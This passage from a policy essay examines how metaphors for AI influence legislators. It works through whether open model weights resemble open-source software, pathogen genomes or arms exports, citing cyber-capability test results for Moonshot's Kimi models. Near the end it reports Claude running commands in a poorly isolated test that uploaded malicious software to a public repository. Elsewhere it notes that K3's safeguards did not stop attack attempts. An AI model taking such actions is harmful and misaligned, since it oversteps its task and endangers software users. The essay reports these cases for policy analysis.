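| Government should regulate AI, all officials | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI, Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Government should regulate AI, Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

Support for regulation rose by 18 points in a year, a far larger change than any metaphor produced in the experiments on the public. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes, and the surveys don't separate the effect of using the new chatbots from the effect of reading about them. But the size of the change suggests that a prominent event may affect opinion more than any choice of words. Perhaps a metaphor is most likely to influence officials just after such an event, when they are looking for an explanation.

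The gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether to regulate AI at all fell from 32 points to 16. The two parties also had similar expectations of AI's risks and benefits, but disagreed more about what to do. A metaphor may therefore convince a Republican official that AI is dangerous without overcoming their opposition to the remedy. People within either party could agree that AI is like a weapon but disagree about whether the government should license it or buy it.

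Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, are less optimistic about co-operation between the parties. They surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied AI laws from Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support across parties at first, partly because AI had no settled definition and neither party was closely identified with the issue. Supporters could present a bill as belonging to whichever policy area offered the least resistance, a tactic that Jacobson and colleagues call subsystem shopping. Co-operation became harder as AI became more closely tied to issues that already divided the parties, lobbying became better organised, and bills moved from setting up study groups to imposing duties.

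The evidence for early bipartisan agreement has weaknesses. Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators contacted answered the survey, about 2%, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. The case studies covered only laws that had passed, so they left out any bill that failed because of partisan disagreement. Still, the later hardening of positions fits a March 2026 Axios report that the lawmakers in the group chat were all Democrats and that political committees favouring lighter rules were spending record sums against state candidates who wanted stricter ones.

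The account of subsystem shopping also suggests that metaphors could matter in a way the experiments did not test. Calling AI a weapon may send a bill to legislators who handle defence, while calling it a product may send it to those who handle consumer protection. Each group has its own habits, experts and party quarrels. A metaphor could therefore affect the law by changing who writes the first draft, even if it changed no legislator's opinion of AI.

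### An experiment that would compare metaphors

None of these experiments gave different groups of officials different metaphors for AI. Schiff and Schiff varied stories and frames, Zelizer varied whether legislators received a briefing, and Sheffer and colleagues varied the description of a disease. A direct test would give groups of legislators different versions of the same AI briefing. One version might describe developers as growing a model, another might call the model a very large autocomplete, and a third would explain training without a metaphor.

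The hardest part would be finding enough legislators. The two-option crime experiment on the public found a gap of only 8 points between its metaphors (61% against 53%), and a small gap takes many people to detect. The number of people that researchers need in each group to detect a gap between two shares, p₁ and p₂, is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For shares of 61% and 53%, n is about 600 for each version of the briefing, so testing three versions would take about 1,800 legislators. A survey with 129 replies, split between two metaphors, could reliably detect only gaps of about 25 points or more.

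A trial run by email would reach enough offices, but it would mostly measure clicks. In-person briefings would be better for measuring opinions, and they could be held at existing meetings. CITP's *The State AI Policy Forum* describes a series of meetings at which Princeton researchers help state legislators learn about AI without promoting particular bills. Researchers could repeat the same trial at many such meetings, over several years if necessary, and pool the results.

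Legislators who heard different versions would also talk to each other. Zelizer's findings on office mates show how quickly a briefing spreads, and a good metaphor is easier to repeat than a page of research. Researchers could reduce this mixing by randomly assigning one version to each meeting, but they would then need more legislators in total.

Right after the briefing, each legislator could privately rank several policies, such as mandatory testing, research funding, chip export limits and no new law. The researchers could repeat the question a month later, then track which bills the legislators sponsored over the next session. They should also test whether the legislators understood the briefing. If a metaphor raised support for mandatory testing by 8 points but left legislators convinced that a released model keeps growing by itself, it would have persuaded them partly by misleading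 them.

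## How can an adviser choose and test a comparison?

Nobody has yet run an experiment comparing the effects of different AI metaphors on legislators, so an adviser can't look up which one works best. The adviser can still check whether a comparison supports the policy that listeners will draw from it, using methods from historians and lawyers that can be applied to AI fairly easily.

### A procedure in six steps

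In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the Harvard historians Richard Neustadt and Ernest May tried to slow officials down between hearing about a problem and deciding what to do. Officials who use their method first list what they know, what is unclear and what they are presuming (Donato, *A Framework for Foresight*, 2024). When someone offers a precedent, they write down how it resembles the present case and how it differs. May thought anyone who couldn't find at least three points of each kind should keep discussing the comparison.

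Neustadt and May's best example was the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy's advisers used few analogies and examined those they did use. Comparing a surprise air strike on Cuba to Pearl Harbor helped persuade Kennedy not to rush into an attack. The advisers dropped less useful comparisons with Suez and the Berlin blockade.

A comparison can mislead even when the two things have many similarities, if none of those similarities matters to the decision. In *Structuring Techlaw*, Crootof and Ard tell lawyers to look for "legally salient characteristics", the traits that matter for the purpose of a particular rule. Wagons and cars both have four wheels, which matters for a rule about axles but not for a speed limit. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* adds the question of which existing agency a metaphor would put in charge.

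An adviser can combine this advice into six steps:

1. Write down the feature of AI that needs explaining and the policy that listeners will probably infer from the comparison.
2. List at least three likenesses and three differences, and mark each one as known, unclear or presumed.
3. Find the feature that the policy depends on, and check that it is a known likeness. If it isn't, drop the comparison or find another argument for the policy.
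4. Tell the audience where the match ends.
5. Add a second comparison that points to a different policy.
6. Set a date for review, and note what evidence would justify an earlier one.

The second step is easier than it looks because, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people who match the parts of two cases tend to notice how those parts differ.

The 2014 Supreme Court case about Aereo shows why the fifth step is useful. Aereo rented customers small antennas that recorded broadcast television and sent it to them over the internet. Its lawyers compared this to a home antenna and video recorder, which were legal. The majority compared it to cable television and ruled against the company, while the dissenting judges compared it to a copy shop that hands out library cards. Crootof and Ard point out that each analogy captured some features of the service and hid others. They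 also warn that choosing between analogies makes it seem that one must fit. A legislature can decide that none does and write a new rule.

Neustadt and May called the last step's question about new evidence "Alexander's Question". The date matters because a law can outlast the comparison behind it. For example, American export controls of the 1990s set thresholds for "high-performance computers" that greatly underestimated how fast the technology would change.

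### Publishing a model's weights

Suppose a minister has to decide whether companies may publish the weights of a model that is good at breaking into computers. One witness compares publication to releasing open-source software, another to publishing a dangerous virus's genome, and a third to exporting arms. Each comparison creates expectations about whether people can defend against the model's misuse, recall the weights once they are published, and enforce restrictions on them.

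| Comparison | Policy it suggests | Defence | Recall | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source software | Allow publication | Outsiders find faults and share fixes | Old copies remain, but users install corrected versions | Licence terms and ordinary law |
| Pathogen genome | Review before publication | Scientists can design vaccines, but protecting people takes months | Impossible | Control over the materials for making the virus |
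| Arms export | License each transfer | Keep the weapon away from enemies | Difficult, though weapons need spare parts | Customs checks and named buyers |

Moonshot, a Chinese company, provides a good test. It published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. In October it released an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, through its own apps and said it would publish the weights by 4 November.

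### Who gains from publication, attackers or defenders?

The software comparison correctly implies that publishing a model lets outsiders examine it without the developer's permission. Testers ran their own copy of K3 for Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and found the model particularly effective at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack.

Finding a fault in a model is much easier than fixing it, though. A programmer who spots a bad line in open-source software can usually correct it, but nobody can yet do the same with a model's weights. Many of the weaknesses that a model exploits are also in other people's software or in people themselves, such as a bank customer's willingness to trust a familiar voice on the phone. *AI is Like…* notes that disclosing software flaws has traditionally helped defenders, but that this may not hold for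 AI, because society can't easily patch the weaknesses that AI exploits.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai, another Chinese company, delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of cybersecurity risk. The delay resembles a custom among security researchers, who often give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. But the software maker knows which flaw to fix, while defenders benefit from a delayed model release only if they can use the model in the meantime to search their own systems for flaws.

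Moonshot's approach was closer to biologists leaving dangerous methods out of a paper. In 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to do this with research on how bird flu could spread between ferrets, although the papers eventually appeared in full. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in a later stage of training, and removed both while keeping ordinary programming tasks.

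Moonshot then tested the result on real, recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use. The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had to find a way to run any code it chose. A version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the version meant for publication succeeded on 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives K3's score as 33.3%. Removing the security material therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points).

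The comparison with a censored paper fails here because a reader can't easily work out the missing methods, but a model that is good at programming apparently can. Another developer might filter its data more thoroughly, but a minister shouldn't assume that removing the dangerous material makes publication safe.

Moonshot defended publication by saying that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open models help people audit old code that rarely gets a security review. The help with audits is a real benefit, but the comparison with closed models leaves out that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they use the models most capable of exploiting flaws. A criminal who can't register gains something from an open model that is slightly worse. But DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, so that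 criminal may already have had a better tool.

Because the test used flaws that were already public, hospitals and councils could block many such attacks by installing updates promptly. The software comparison suggests this policy, unlike the arms comparison.

### Can anyone take the weights back?

Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. The same is true of open-source software, but this matters less there because people who run faulty software usually want the corrected version. Somebody who uses a model to commit crimes has no reason to replace it with a safer one.

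In June 2026, by contrast, foreign nationals inside and outside the United States lost access to two of Anthropic's closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Sherman's article on export control. No one could have cut off their access if they had had their own copies of the models.

The genome is therefore the best match on recall, and the policy of reviewing a model before publication depends on this feature. Crootof and Ard think that significant or irreversible threats can justify a precautionary approach, in which the developer has to show that a technology is safe enough. They also warn that caution can do harm. For example, American regulators' wariness of irradiating food may have led to deaths from bacterial infection that the treatment could have prevented. Chinese scientists published the new coronavirus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine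 design within days. A long review before publication would have delayed that work, so a review of AI models should probably have a deadline and apply only to models that test above a set level of danger.

### Who could enforce a rule?

An arms licence works when officials can see a shipment and stop it. They have rarely been able to do this with software. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, but Phil Zimmermann's program PGP reached other countries soon after its release in 1991. Supporters later printed its source code in books, which they could export legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into computers. The US government relaxed most of the restrictions in 2000. Published model weights are even harder to control, because the developer gives them to everyone at once and there is no buyer to check.

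Moonshot is also outside the reach of an American licensing law. The United States can try to restrict the company's supply of chips, but in July the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips. If the accusation is true, even controls on physical goods were not fully effective.

The genome comparison suggests looking for a physical step after the download where companies can run checks. Someone who downloads a virus's genome still needs DNA, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders against the genomes of known pathogens. Someone who downloads K3 still needs chips to run it. Its 2.8 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few criminals own that many chips, but they can rent them, so cloud companies could check customers' identities. The match is only partial, because a cloud company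 may not know what a customer's model is doing, whereas a DNA company can read the order, and because smaller models need far fewer chips.

Licence terms, the usual tool for open-source software, do little against criminals. K3's weights came with a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Firms that want to sell a product will take the licence into account, but it won't deter a gang that wants to extort a hospital.

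Governments can test a model before its weights are released. K3 became available as a service on 16 July 2026, with the weights due by 27 July, and British and American government testers examined it for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 took full control in none of 41 tasks involving flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google Chrome. The most capable comparison models did so in 20 on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot published the weights anyway, and neither government could have forbidden it.

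By October, Moonshot's next model was solving more than twice as many tasks as K3 on the company's own test, so a review date three months away would suit this case better than one three years away.

After working through the steps, the adviser might tell the minister:

> Publishing these weights is like publishing a virus's genome in that nobody can take either back. But using the weights takes rented computers instead of a laboratory, and no vaccine protects against every attack. The weights also resemble open-source software, because researchers and defenders can use them without asking the company. I would test the most capable models before publication and pay for faster security updates. We should review this in three months, or sooner if a smaller model can do the same things.

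### Describing the system literally

The adviser could also avoid comparisons and say, "Moonshot has published a file of about three trillion numbers. Anyone who rents enough chips can use it to attack software that hasn't been updated, and nobody can withdraw it." That is shorter than the version with two comparisons, and a minister can understand it without knowing anything about viruses.

Inie, Zukerman and Bender (2026) want people to go further and stop describing AI in human terms. According to Glessmer's (2026) summary, *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on “De-anthropomorphizing ‘AI’”*, they sort such terms into eight categories, including thinking, emotion, communication and human roles. They suggest replacing "artificial intelligence" with "probabilistic automation", "answer" with "output", and "ChatGPT assisted students" with "the students used ChatGPT". They expect the change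 to reduce misplaced trust and make it clearer who is accountable.

An official can make some of these substitutions without losing information, such as saying "wrong output" instead of "hallucination", or asking what a model is good *for* instead of what it is good *at*. Freire and colleagues consider "model" and "system" less personifying than "being" or "friend".

Other substitutions make a description less accurate. If officials always make a person or company the subject of the verb, they might say that Anthropic used Claude to put malicious software in a public repository, which implies that somebody at Anthropic chose to. It would be better to say that Anthropic ran Claude in a badly isolated test, and that Claude generated and ran the commands that uploaded the software. This wording still shows the company's responsibility, but doesn't imply that a person decided to upload the software.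 The term "probabilistic automation" can also mislead. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, cite research in which people associated "artificial intelligence" with more competence than terms such as "machine learning". But lowering listeners' expectations is an improvement only if those expectations were too high.

Literal description is also harder than it sounds. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* discusses work by Murray-Rust and colleagues, who treat "training", "bias" and "black box" as metaphors that specialists have stopped noticing. "Learning", for example, can suggest that a model generalises as a person does. The article also quotes Jack Stilgoe's response to a headline about AI needing guardrails because it could be on a dangerous path. He asked whether guardrails would help, or whether a different path would be better.

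The main drawback of a literal description is that readers may not understand it. Bender and Inie concede that technical descriptions mean little to the average user, though they think writers still have a duty to find clear wording. Gentner and Smith observe that analogy is often the most effective way to learn a new kind of relationship. A legislator who has never come across a product whose makers didn't specify its behaviour may learn more from hearing that AI is "grown" than from a paragraph about adjusting weights. Literal descriptions may lose less of a legislator's attention than advisers fear, since facts drew about as much interest from state legislators as stories did in Schiff and Schiff's experiment. An adviser could sensibly try the literal version on a colleague from another field first, then add a comparison only for the part the colleague doesn't follow.

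### Choosing a comparison because it persuades

In 2002 a judge ordered Microsoft to include its rival Sun's version of Java with Windows. Gentner and Smith quote someone who asked online whether every six-pack of Coke should also include a can of Pepsi. The comparison is funny and easy to remember, but it leaves out Microsoft's monopoly in operating systems, which was central to the case against it.

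Advisers face similar temptations. Crootof and Ard note that whoever wins a battle of analogies often wins the larger argument, which gives lawyers a reason to promote misleading ones. A carmaker might prefer "self-driving car" to "driverless car" because "self-driving" makes the vehicle sound responsible for a crash and draws attention away from the people who designed it. Scientific American's *The Misleading Power of Internet Metaphors* similarly argues that words such as "cloud" and "smart" encourage complacency.

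An adviser who wants to persuade can reasonably use the more memorable of two comparisons if both pass the third step. A comparison becomes manipulative when it persuades through a part that doesn't match. A campaigner who calls published weights a bioweapon recipe evokes the death toll of a pandemic, which Moonshot's hacking test doesn't support. If a company calls them ordinary open-source software, it implies that flaws will be fixed quickly, which hasn't been shown for models. Advisers can check for manipulation by asking whether they would be comfortable giving the audience the list of differences from the second step.

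A minister in a private briefing may hear only one side, so an advocate can't count on opponents to point out the differences. Relying on opponents is reasonable in court, where Aereo's lawyers faced lawyers for the broadcasters. Listeners can't be relied on to guard against a metaphor's influence either, since hardly anyone in the original crime experiment named the metaphor as an influence on their answer.

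The hardest case is an adviser who expects a catastrophe and thinks an exaggerated comparison would prevent it. Officials who discover the exaggeration may discount the next warning, even if it is accurate. The adviser may also be wrong about the danger. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned that a researcher who labels part of a program "UNDERSTAND" may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". An adviser who stops listing the differences between AI and what it is being compared to also risks misleading himself or herself.
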